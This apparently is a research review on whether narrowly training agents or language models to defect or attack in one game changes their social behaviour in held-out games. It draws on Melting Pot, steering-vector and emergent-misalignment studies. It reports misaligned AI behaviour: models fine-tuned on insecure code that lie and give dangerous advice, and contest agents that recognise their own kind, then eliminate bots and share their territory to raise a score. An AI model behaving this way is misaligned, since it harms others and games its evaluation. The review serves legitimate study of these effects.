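# Testing whether narrow selfish or aggressive training changes an agent's social behavior in other games

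## The question and the games used to study it

Suppose an agent, here a computer program that observes a game and chooses moves in it, can already play ten games with other players. Its developers then train it further in only one of them, rewarding it for defecting, that is, for taking its own gain at the others' expense. The question is how the agent will now play the other nine. It may have become more selfish in all of them, or it may play them exactly as before because it learned only which move is rewarded in the tenth.

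Such further training of an already capable agent, on a single game or a single kind of behavior, is called narrow training. The nine untouched games are held-out games, used only to measure the effects. If the agent changes in all of them, the training has probably shifted a disposition, which is a tendency to treat others in a certain way across games with different rules, appearances and actions. If the agent changes only where something in a held-out game resembles the training game, it has acquired a game-bound habit. Training can also produce a mixture of the two, and much of the difficulty is in distinguishing the disposition from the habit.

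### How the agents learn

Many of the agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favor the actions that brought more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. Some agents start as neural networks with random parameters, so they learn about other players only by playing.

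Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next word across a very large body of text, so it learns a good deal about promises, cheating and revenge before it is given a game to play. Fine-tuning is any later, smaller round of training that adjusts the pretrained model, through either worked examples or reinforcement learning. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it, on one repeated game and then tested it on four others.

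The expectation that the effects of narrow training might spread comes largely from research on language models that did not involve games. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave broadly. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this did not happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. However, Dubiński and colleagues later drew some misalignment out of a model trained on the educational code by using prompts that resembled its training data.

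### The Prisoner's Dilemma and two relatives

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so, is called a social dilemma.

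Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a more exact test that some neighboring games also pass. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives.

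Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can respond to earlier moves. A tit-for-tat partner, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If w is the probability that another round follows, a player who always cooperates with this partner can expect 3/(1 − w) points in total. A player who always defects gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating therefore earns more when w exceeds one third. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of language models in repeated dilemmas, agents faced the same opponents again with a probability of, for example, 99%. At that probability, and with the payoffs above, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns an expected 300 points, while always defecting earns 103.

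Repetition gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a partner who always defects. It makes reciprocity worthwhile, which means cooperating more with a partner who has cooperated than with one who has defected. Reciprocity also makes the number of defections hard to interpret on its own, since an agent that exploits cooperators and an agent that only retaliates against defectors can defect equally often.

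Stag Hunt removes greed as a reason to defect. It is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In the version that Leibo and colleagues give, two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator therefore lowers a player's payoff from 4 to 3, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

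In Chicken, players have a greed motive to defect but no fear motive. Two drivers head for each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves both crash. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Each player therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other. Tennant and colleagues used a version in which mutual cooperation gives only 2 points each, so the pair earns the most, 5 points in total, when exactly one player defects. That version fails the condition 2R > T + S, and a player who always cooperates in it serves the common good less well than the label "cooperation" suggests.

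| The player's own points | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best single-round reply to a cooperator | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Best single-round reply to a defector | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

The last two rows are relevant to the agent with ten games. If training in the Prisoner's Dilemma has made it care only about its own points, it should still cooperate in Stag Hunt with a partner it expects to cooperate, because defecting would lose it a point. If it defects anyway, selfishness is a poor explanation. It may distrust its partner, want to outscore its partner rather than earn as many points as it can, or have learned to pick the move that used to mean "defect". More defection in every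 game therefore does not necessarily mean more selfishness, and a test needs games in which these explanations predict different moves.

### Cooperation in a world with space and time

In the games so far, cooperating is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas take time, that cooperation comes in degrees, and that people can often see what others are starting to do before they commit themselves. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, a game played over many steps in a small world, where cooperating or defecting takes a long series of actions. Cooperation and defection are therefore properties of a policy rather than of any single move.

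One of their two examples is Gathering. Two players move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a while. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for some time. The shooter gets no points for this but can then collect apples undisturbed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, with eight possible actions at each step. None of these actions is labeled "defect", so the researchers classified policies by how often a player fires while both are present. Policies below a lower threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher threshold count as defecting, and some may fall between.

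The researchers relate these worlds to the small games through a procedure called empirical game-theoretic analysis. They have policies from the cooperative and defecting groups play one another in every combination, then average the points. The averages estimate R, P, S and T for a game in which each player makes a single choice at the start between a cooperative policy and a defecting one. If the estimates satisfy the inequalities above, the world is a sequential social dilemma. Gathering meets this condition under some settings, and so does the second example, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are near when one of them catches it.

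Gathering and Wolfpack can both reduce to the same Prisoner's Dilemma, but they require very different skills. Defecting in Gathering takes skill because the player must aim at a moving rival, whereas a peaceful player can nearly ignore the other. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and hunting together takes coordination. An agent that learns to attack in Gathering therefore learns both to prefer having the rival out of the way and to aim well enough to remove it. Only the preference could make it a worse partner in Wolfpack for social reasons. If its Wolfpack score changes, the cause could just as well be a change in skill, and the two can't be distinguished from the score alone.

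### Measuring spillover

Spillover is a change in behavior in untrained games caused by what the narrow training rewarded, beyond the change that comparable training also produces. To measure it, researchers need two copies of the same starting agent. One copy, the selfish arm, gets the narrow training. The other, the control arm, gets comparable training without the selfish or aggressive content. Let g be any score of social behavior in a held-out game, such as the share of decisions in which the agent cooperates. Then:

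**spillover on g = (g after − g before, in the selfish arm) − (g after − g before, in the control arm)**

For example, both copies might cooperate in 70% of decisions before training. After training, the selfish arm cooperates in 50% and the control arm in 58%. The selfish arm has fallen by 20 percentage points and the control arm by 12, so the spillover is −8 percentage points. When both arms are copies of one agent, they share the same "before" score, which cancels out, so the spillover is the difference between the two "after" scores. The "before" score is still useful for checking whether the control training changed the agent too.

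A plain before-and-after comparison would have shown the full 20 points. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. It followed seven families of language models through the ordinary stages of pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations, and further optimization for preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another in seven social dilemmas. In a three-player form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two and sees up to forty past rounds, the pretrained models cooperated in about 54% of decisions on average. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, they cooperated in 13% to 16%, depending on the payoffs, and after the last stage in 9% to 12%. This kind of training is meant to make models follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic scorers prefer, not to make them selfish.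 If one of the training stages had happened to include some rewarded defection, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole drop to it.

The 54% is close to the 50% expected from random choice between two options, so part of the fall may come from models that had been answering more or less at random and then stopped doing so. If so, a selfish reward did not cause that part of the fall either.

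The fine-tuning experiment by Tennant and colleagues has the same weakness in a plainer form. Before training, their model rarely answered the payoff-table prompt with a permitted move. The training penalized every illegal answer, so it taught the model the answer format along with a way of playing, and there was hardly any earlier behavior to compare with. Fine-tuning has side effects outside games too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning on quite harmless examples can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. The insecure-code experiment is persuasive largely because it had a comparison arm, which presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats that arm as the control that defines the phenomenon.

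### New partners, new maps and different games

Researchers use "generalization" to mean at least three abilities an agent may have, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another.

An agent may meet new partners in a game it knows, a new map of that game, or a different game. DeepMind's test suite Melting Pot measures the first case, in which the agent has had free access to the game world but meets unfamiliar players in it (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022, *Melting Pot 2.0*). On a new map, the rewards and the rules by which the world changes stay fixed, and only the starting arrangement differs, such as where the walls and cooking pots stand in a kitchen game (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*). In a different game, the rules or the rewards change, as they do between the Prisoner's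 Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

Agents that play well with new partners may still fail on new maps, and the reverse is also true. Jha and colleagues built a simple game in which two players must reach two separate target squares. Agents trained with many partners on one fixed layout played fairly well with strangers there, but failed once the squares moved. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found the opposite in a foraging game where both players must stand on the same goal. Agents trained on many layouts, but only with themselves as partner, handled new goal positions well and did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the partner and the layout were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained on a variety of both. The two teams' results differ on how well training on varied layouts alone prepares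 an agent for strangers, since in the target-square game it was enough for nearly perfect play with them.

In all of these experiments the players share one reward, so nobody gains by defecting. The experiments measure whether an agent is able to work with others, and failing in an unfamiliar kitchen does not mean it has become hostile to its partner. For the agent with ten games, a further question is how it treats others in a different game where it could profit at their expense. If it defects against strangers in its training game, and also on new maps, then its behavior does not depend on the partner or the layout. But it could still defect in both tests because of a habit tied to that game's rules, look or buttons.

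Test games differ from the training game to varying degrees. Tennant and colleagues used four test games with different payoffs and renamed the two moves, but the model still read a table of the same shape in a prompt with almost the same wording. Switching from Gathering to Wolfpack changes the aim of the game and what counts as defecting, but the player is still on a similar grid with the same eight actions. A change in behavior in a held-out game is weaker evidence of a disposition when that game shares more of these features with the training game.

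## What Melting Pot measures and what it does not

Melting Pot is an open-source suite of multi-player games from DeepMind. It first appeared in 2021, and version 2.0 more than doubled its size a year later, to over 50 game worlds and over 250 tests. Many of the worlds are social dilemmas that could serve as held-out games for the agent with ten games, but the suite's test procedure was designed to measure how well agents play with unfamiliar players.

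### From game world to score

In Melting Pot, a substrate is a game world, including the map, the objects on it, the rules and the rewards, but not the players. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) do not give agents the rules, so the agents have to play to find out what earns points. An agent usually sees a small color image of its surroundings, which reaches nine squares ahead, one behind and five to either side.

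Version 2.0 added roles, which let players in the same substrate have different views and actions. In Daycare, for example, a parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, while a child can reach only the shrubs and needs the parent's help to get fruit from the trees.

Before the test, developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. During training, they may show the agents other players' rewards, which the agents won't see during the test. They must not train the agents on the tests themselves.

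In a test, pre-trained bots that the agents have never met take some of the player slots. These bots are the background population, and the agents under test are the focal agents. A substrate together with a particular background population is called a scenario. The focal agents get no further training during the test, but they can remember and respond to what happened earlier in the episode.

The designers trained most of the bots by reinforcement learning, often with extra rewards for the behavior they wanted. For more complicated behavior, they taught a bot several simple routines and wrote a short script to switch between them. One bot made this way cleans a shared river only while other players are cleaning it.

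Scenarios come in two main modes. Resident mode makes the focal agents the majority and tests whether their way of playing holds up when a few unfamiliar bots join. Visitor mode makes them the minority, so they have to fit in with the bots' habits. The river game, Clean Up, has both. In one resident scenario, three bots that never clean join four focal agents. In one visitor scenario, three focal agents join four bots that clean a lot and never react if the visitors do no cleaning. The 2021 version also had a universalization mode, in which copies of one agent fill every slot, to show what happens if everyone behaves as that agent does.

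The main score is the mean return of the focal agents, where an agent's return is its total reward in an episode. If there are m focal agents with expected returns R₁ to Rₘ, then:

**focal return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m**

The bots' points do not count toward the score. To compare scenarios with different point scales, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the focal return so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" that they trained directly on that scenario.

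They also propose two secondary measures. One is the mean return of the background population, which would show whether the focal agents do well at the bots' expense. The other is inequality among the bots' returns, which would show whether any harm or benefit falls on a few of them. Both suit a spillover test better than the main score does, but they are still indirect, because a bot's return can fall when its partner is clumsy rather than hostile.

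### What ordinary agents achieve

For the benchmark, Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Two of them, ACB and V-MPO, are general-purpose, and the third, OPRE, was made for multiplayer games. They ran each algorithm three times in every substrate and trained each agent for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" agents, which share their rewards during training and so learn to raise the group's average.

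ACB had the highest average score, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE, although ACB had come last in 2021. The researchers think it improved mainly because they added a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had. They did not tune the algorithms carefully and warn against treating the ranking as final.

Prosocial agents scored lower overall than self-interested ones, but they did better in several social dilemmas. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. They also did best in Melting Pot's versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and in two versions of Commons Harvest, a game about a shared food supply.

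None of the agents learned to cooperate in Coins, a two-player game in which each player can take the other's coins, so they would be poor starting agents for a spillover experiment in that game. Further selfish training would have no cooperation to remove, and a finding of "no spillover" would be uninformative. This problem doesn't show in the rescaled scores, because random play does so badly in Coins that every trained agent scores well by comparison. The researchers noticed the lack of cooperation only by watching the agents play.

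In the Collaborative Cooking games, scores were close to random play. In one scenario the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of a skilled bot's way, while the trained agents interfered. The researchers had left out the extra rewards for intermediate steps that earlier studies of cooking games used. The suite has a setting that turns these rewards on during training, and a spillover experiment would probably need it.

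### Games that suit a spillover test

Together, the eight substrates in the table cover neglect of a shared resource, theft, violence, lack of generosity and poor coordination. Their rules and rewards come from Agapiou and colleagues.

| Substrate | Players | What a player earns | How a player can harm others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | 1 per apple | Eat without ever cleaning; remove a player for 50 steps with a beam |
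| Commons Harvest: Open | 7 | 1 per apple | Eat the last apples of a patch; drive others off with a beam |
| Coins | 2 | 1 per coin of either color | Take a coin of the partner's color, which costs the partner 2 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Red: 1 for the eater. Green: 2, split among all. Blue: 3, split among the others. Orange: −0.1 for the eater | Eat only red, so that the supply runs down; eat orange, which destroys red mushrooms |
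| Gift Refinements | 6 | 1 per token consumed | Accept gifts and return none |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Random payouts from each painted wall, at a rate of 0.01 per step | Paint over or destroy walls; remove a player for good with two hits |
| Stag Hunt in the Matrix | 2 or 8 | 4 for stag with stag, 0 for stag with hare, 2 for hare in any case | Choose hare and leave a stag player with 0 |
| Collaborative Cooking | 2 to 9 | Points for soup delivered | Block the way; leave one's share of the work undone |

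In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard beside a river that steadily collects pollution. The apples grow more slowly as pollution rises, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Cleaning the river earns no reward and takes a player away from the orchard. Some bots always clean, some never do, and some join in only when at least two or three other players are cleaning. An agent that has become more selfish should clean less, even when its cleaning would lead bots of the third kind to join in.

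In Commons Harvest, an eaten apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 2.5% with three or more apples, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one, and zero with none, so an emptied patch stays empty. A player alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but with others around, someone else may take it first. A useful extra test is therefore to let the agent play alone. If it still strips the patches bare, it has failed to learn how apples grow, and its behavior in a group is weak evidence of how it treats others.

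Coins separates gain from harm more clearly. Half of the coins match each player's color. When a player takes a mismatched coin, that player gains 1 and the partner loses 2, so the pair loses a point. If both ignore color and collect equally often, both average about zero. The bots range from one that takes only its own color to one that takes everything. Others retaliate, including one that allows two mismatched coins within 150 steps but responds to a third by taking coins of both colors for the next 150. These bots let a tester see whether an agent takes mismatched coins with every partner, only with those that don't retaliate, or only with those that did so first.

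In Externality Mushrooms, what an agent eats affects the other players immediately. With five players, a red mushroom gives its eater 1 point, a green one gives everybody 0.4, and a blue one gives each of the other four 0.75 and the eater nothing. Digesting a green mushroom also freezes the eater for 5 steps, and a blue one for 10. The orange mushroom makes this game better than most in the suite at separating greed from hostility. An agent that eats one loses 0.1 points and has a 25% chance of destroying each red mushroom. An agent that only wants points should avoid orange mushrooms, so eating more of them would suggest spite, or perhaps bad steering.

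Gift Refinements measures generosity. Players pick up tokens and can consume them for a point each or give them away. A raw token turns into three better ones when a player gives it to someone, and each of those turns into three when given again. One token can become nine this way, but only if players trust one another to give something back. Players cannot attack each other, so an agent that has become violent without becoming stingy should play this game much as before.

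Territory: Rooms puts each of nine players in a separate room with walls to paint. A painted wall starts to give reward once the paint has dried for 25 steps. Players can easily earn reward by staying in their own rooms, but they can also shoot their way through the walls. Two hits remove a rival for the rest of the episode, and others can then claim its walls. One scenario fills all the other rooms with bots that do nothing. Any attack on them is unprovoked but can also earn reward, so the orange mushrooms are a useful complement.

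Stag Hunt in the Matrix is one of a family of substrates that turn the small payoff tables into games with space and time. Players walk around and collect tokens that stand for stag or hare. When one player hits another with a beam, both score points based on the proportions of tokens they carry. Suppose one player's tokens are 80% stag and the other's are 50% stag. The first player scores 0.8 × (4 × 0.5) + 0.2 × 2 = 2 points, and the second scores 0.5 × (4 × 0.8) + 0.5 × 2 = 2.6. Cooperation is therefore a matter of degree, and a tester can measure it directly by the share of stag tokens. As in the simpler Stag Hunt, a purely selfish agent should still choose stag when paired with a reliable stag player.

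The same family includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, a natural choice for the training game, and Chicken, whose results need to be interpreted with caution. In the suite's Chicken, two peaceful players get 3 points each. If one player is aggressive and the other peaceful, the aggressive player gets 5 and the peaceful one gets 2, so together they earn 7 points instead of 6. The unequal pair also has the higher total in the version that Tennant and colleagues used. Agapiou and colleagues recommend that an agent facing a tit-for-tat bot take turns with it at being aggressive, so more aggressive moves in this game need not mean worse treatment of the partner.

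Collaborative Cooking gives players no incentive to act selfishly, because they need each other's work to make and deliver soup. It serves as a test for a general loss of skill.

A tester who can run only a few games could choose them by how much agents' scores vary, because a game in which all agents score alike is unlikely to reveal a change in one of them. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) chose four of Melting Pot's 37 non-zero-sum games this way, based on how much the models' scores had varied in earlier tests.

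### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that drew more than 600 participants. Teams tried hard to raise the focal return with agents they submitted for four substrates: Clean Up, Territory: Rooms, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, and Allelopathic Harvest. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players do best if they all plant berries of the same color, but they disagree about which color.

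Participants could practice on 22 public scenarios. The organizers ranked the 23 finalist teams on 51 other scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

The winning entry used separate hand-written rules for each substrate and no learning. In Territory, its agents began by turning around and firing their paint beams in a fixed pattern. Any neighbor that did not do the same had to be a bot. The agents then hunted the bots and divided up the land. Another leading team, which did use learning, also had its agents identify one another by how they painted their first walls.

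Across the top twelve teams, high focal returns often came with poor returns for the background population, especially among the hand-written entries. The organizers had defined cooperative intelligence as reaching one's own goals while also helping the group, and they deliberately chose scenarios where agents could do both. Even so, one video shows two focal agents killing the only bot on the map, which the focal return rewarded, and then sharing its territory.

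The contest revealed several kinds of overfitting. Teams tuned their agents to raise the score at the bots' expense. The two highest-ranked teams did very well in a few substrates and badly in others, which their average scores did not show. The organizers also suspect that the final scenarios were more like the practice ones than intended. They concluded that they should have ranked teams separately in each substrate, varied the scenarios more and used several measures of welfare.

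The recognition signals matter most for a spillover test, because an agent can be fully cooperative with its own kind and ruthless with everyone else. Testing it only with copies of itself or only with bots would miss one of these behaviors, so a tester has to do both and keep the results separate.

### Language models as players

Language models need more help than the contest entries and benchmark agents, which chose moves directly from what they saw on the map. In *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a program turns the map into text, and the prompt explains the rules. The language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, chooses a strategy and outputs instructions, such as a coordinate to move to. Another program, written by hand, then finds the path and carries out the individual steps.

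The model also guesses in words what strategy another player is following, then uses each guess to predict that player's next choice. A guess has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

**new V = V + 0.3 × (r − V)**

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The system acts on a guess once its value reaches 0.7. A value that starts at zero reaches that threshold after four correct predictions in a row.

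Cross and colleagues tested the system in 30 scenarios across four substrates. It scored higher than the reinforcement learning agents in a kitchen game and in two versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OPRE scored highest overall. GPT-4 often reasoned well about its partner there. When a bot opened by defecting, GPT-4 defected in return until the bot began to cooperate, then resumed cooperating. But it wasted time walking across the map for tokens when others were closer. Newer models may be better at this.

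This arrangement helps a spillover test because a single model can play every substrate through text. The hand-written program controls movement, so fine-tuning the model in one game would also have little effect on its motor skill in the others. But people have to write the rules and instructions for each game, and some of the agent's behavior may come from that text. Similar wording in two prompts could also cause a habit from one game to appear in the other. Some research on how language-model agents generalize has moved to Concordia, a separate platform that the contest organizers chose for their next event. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) also uses it.

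### What a spillover test would have to add

Measuring spillover requires changing the game, not just the partners, so testers need one agent that can play several games.

The benchmark contains no such agent. Each of its agents was trained and tested in a single substrate. Leibo and colleagues noted when they introduced the suite that a policy for one substrate can't simply be transferred to another, because the observations and available actions can differ. Testers would therefore have to give all the chosen substrates a common set of observations and actions, then train the agent in all of them before the narrow training. Otherwise, its behavior in a held-out game would mostly reflect unfamiliarity with the game.

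How a tester assigns actions to buttons matters because firing a beam does different things in different games. In Clean Up it removes a player, in Stag Hunt in the Matrix it starts the exchange in which both players earn their points, and in Gift Refinements it delivers a gift. Suppose the same button fires all of these beams, and an agent has learned in Territory to fire at anyone who comes near. Either a habit of firing or general hostility should make the agent more violent in Clean Up, but the habit alone should make it more generous in Gift Refinements, while hostility should make it less generous. Giving each kind of beam its own button rules out this comparison, but it also removes one way a habit could be mistaken for a disposition.

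The starting agent must also cooperate at least some of the time in the held-out games. In the benchmark, ordinary self-interested training often failed to produce such an agent, so the prosocial variant may be a better starting point.

Melting Pot's designers made bots aggressive in two ways, either of which could serve as narrow training in aggression. They rewarded some agents directly for firing at others. They then trained more agents alongside these, with no special reward, and the second group also became aggressive, presumably because they had to survive among attackers. Direct reward is better for a spillover test because the tester knows exactly what the training rewarded.

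After training, the aggressive agent and its control arm should meet the same bots in the same held-out games. The existing suite is most useful here because its bots are ready-made and their behavior is known. The score has to change, however, because an agent among Clean Up bots that do all the cleaning earns most by never cleaning, and testers cannot tell from its return whether it would have helped if needed. They should record what the agents do, such as cleaning, stealing, giving and firing, and toward whom. The substrates already register many of these events, which the designers used as reward signals for their bots. The benchmark's three training runs per substrate would also be too few to detect a modest effect.

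Two general arXiv searches for papers on Melting Pot found no study whose title or excerpt described training an agent to be selfish or aggressive in one substrate and then measuring its behavior in others. The searches could have missed a study that used different keywords. Two papers come fairly close. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six substrates for training, including Clean Up, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it studies how agents adapt to different teammates and opponents. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) gives game characters distinct personas within one shared policy. In three substrates, the researchers could identify a character's persona from its play, out of ten options, in 56% to 69% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. An agent's style of play can therefore be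 distinct enough to recognize within a game, but these figures come from each game separately and don't show whether a style learned in one would appear in another.

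## The case that selfish training shifts a general disposition

Whether a style of play learned in one game appears in others may depend on what the agent learned before it played any games. A pretrained language model has learned from text to predict how selfish, dishonest and generous people behave. It may therefore already have several general patterns of social behavior, including a selfish one. If so, rewarding one selfish act could strengthen the whole selfish pattern, including behavior that was never rewarded.

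Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), relate this idea to the Persona Selection Model, in which pretraining gives a language model a large repertoire of characters and later training brings out and refines one of them.

A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that 80% of the characters a model might play are fair-minded and defect in 10% of rounds, while 20% are selfish and defect in 90%. For someone who sees the model defect once, the probability that it is playing a selfish character rises from 20% to 69%:

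**0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69**

After two defections it is 95%. Anyone who concludes that the character is selfish will also expect it to keep the money in a sharing game.

Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect, though it does not follow this formula. Whenever defection earns a reward, training strengthens whatever in the model made defection more likely. That might be a selfish character, which pretraining has already linked to many situations, or a rule such as "choose the second option in this prompt", which the model would have to learn from scratch. If the character is the easier way to earn the reward, strengthening it should change the model's behavior even in games that look nothing like the first. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues describes emergent misalignment, which fits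 this account, but the evidence for it comes mostly from outside games.

The argument needs evidence that a single internal cause affects a model's behavior in several games, and that rewarding the model in one game changes that cause.

### One internal cause, several games

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for such a cause in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They started with the Dictator Game, in which one player receives 100 units and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player. The second player has no say, so a first player who cares only about their own money gives nothing. People give about 28% on average.

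The researchers told the model to play as either a generous or a selfish person, using prompts that differed by a single word. On average, it gave away 49.1% as a generous player, 22.1% as a selfish one, and 46.4% with no such instruction.

The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the two prompts using sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activity down into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. They selected the 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) most strongly associated with the difference between the prompts. They then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to their values under the selfish one. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when they changed 328 features that are relatively active in tasks requiring step-by-step reasoning, compared with 0.6 points when they changed 328 others chosen at random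 from the selection.

They also combined the differences into a steering vector, a fixed pattern that can be added to the model's activity or subtracted from it while it writes an answer:

**steered activity = original activity + α × steering vector**

A positive α pushes the model toward the generous pattern and a negative α toward the selfish one. The vector came entirely from the Dictator Game, but it also changed the model's choices in three other games:

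- In the Trust Game, an investor sends money to a second player. The amount grows on the way, and the second player decides whether to return any of it. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1.
- In the Public Goods Game, players contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. Positive steering raised the model's contributions and negative steering lowered them.
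- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing or almost nothing. Positive steering raised both the offers that the model made and the smallest offer it would accept.

The vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to three trick questions that also call for a number, so it does not simply push numbers up or down.

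The second player's higher demands in the Ultimatum Game are odd if the vector represents altruism. Someone who cares more about the other player should accept a smaller share, because rejecting an offer leaves both with nothing. Demanding more looks like a concern for fairness, or perhaps just a tendency to favor equal splits. Some of the selected features do make the model more likely to write words such as "equal" and "split", and positive steering moved its gifts in the Dictator Game toward half. The trick questions would not reveal such a tendency because they do not involve dividing anything.

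Steering can also change how a model explains its choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model steered strongly away from altruism in the Dictator Game wrote that it should keep as much as possible because its choice would have no later consequences. When steered toward altruism, it wrote about making a difference to the other player. The word "kind" appeared an average of 1.1 times per answer with steering toward altruism, 0.02 times without steering, and never with equally strong steering away from altruism. The model's whole way of reasoning about the game seems to change along with the amount it gives, as one would expect if it had switched to a different character.

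However, some apparent dispositions depend on particular words. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated in nearly every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma as long as the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the researchers changed the payoffs or the story around the game. When they renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an unsteady mixture of the two. These models had a strong tendency to choose the word "Cooperate", which is narrower than a tendency to treat others well.

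The steering experiments support the first part of the argument reasonably well, at least for small games described in text. They do not address the second part, because the researchers altered the model's activity directly rather than rewarding it for selfish play.

### A reward for defection

*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) comes closest to testing the second part. They used reinforcement learning to maximize a language model's payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. The opponent presumably did little to retaliate, because in a long game with a tit-for-tat partner the model would have earned more by cooperating. With the payoffs from earlier, defecting for 100 rounds against a partner who always cooperates earns 400 points, while cooperating earns 300.

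The researchers then gave the model three tests outside its training game. One was the Dictator Game, where a player earns the most by keeping everything.

Another was Social Value Orientation, a task in which a person allocates resources between themselves and others. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes it as a measure of how much weight a person gives to the welfare of others relative to their own. The result is an angle. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), the horizontal axis is the player's own reward and the vertical axis is the average reward of the others. For a player who earns something:

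**angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)**

| Orientation | Angle | An allocation that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | 5 for oneself, 10 for the other (63°) |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 10 for each (45°) |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | 10 for oneself, 0 for the other (0°) |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | 10 for oneself, a loss of 5 for the other (−27°) |

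The angle distinguishes indifference from hostility. Someone who gives no weight to others' outcomes scores near 0°, while someone who wants others to have less scores well below 0°.

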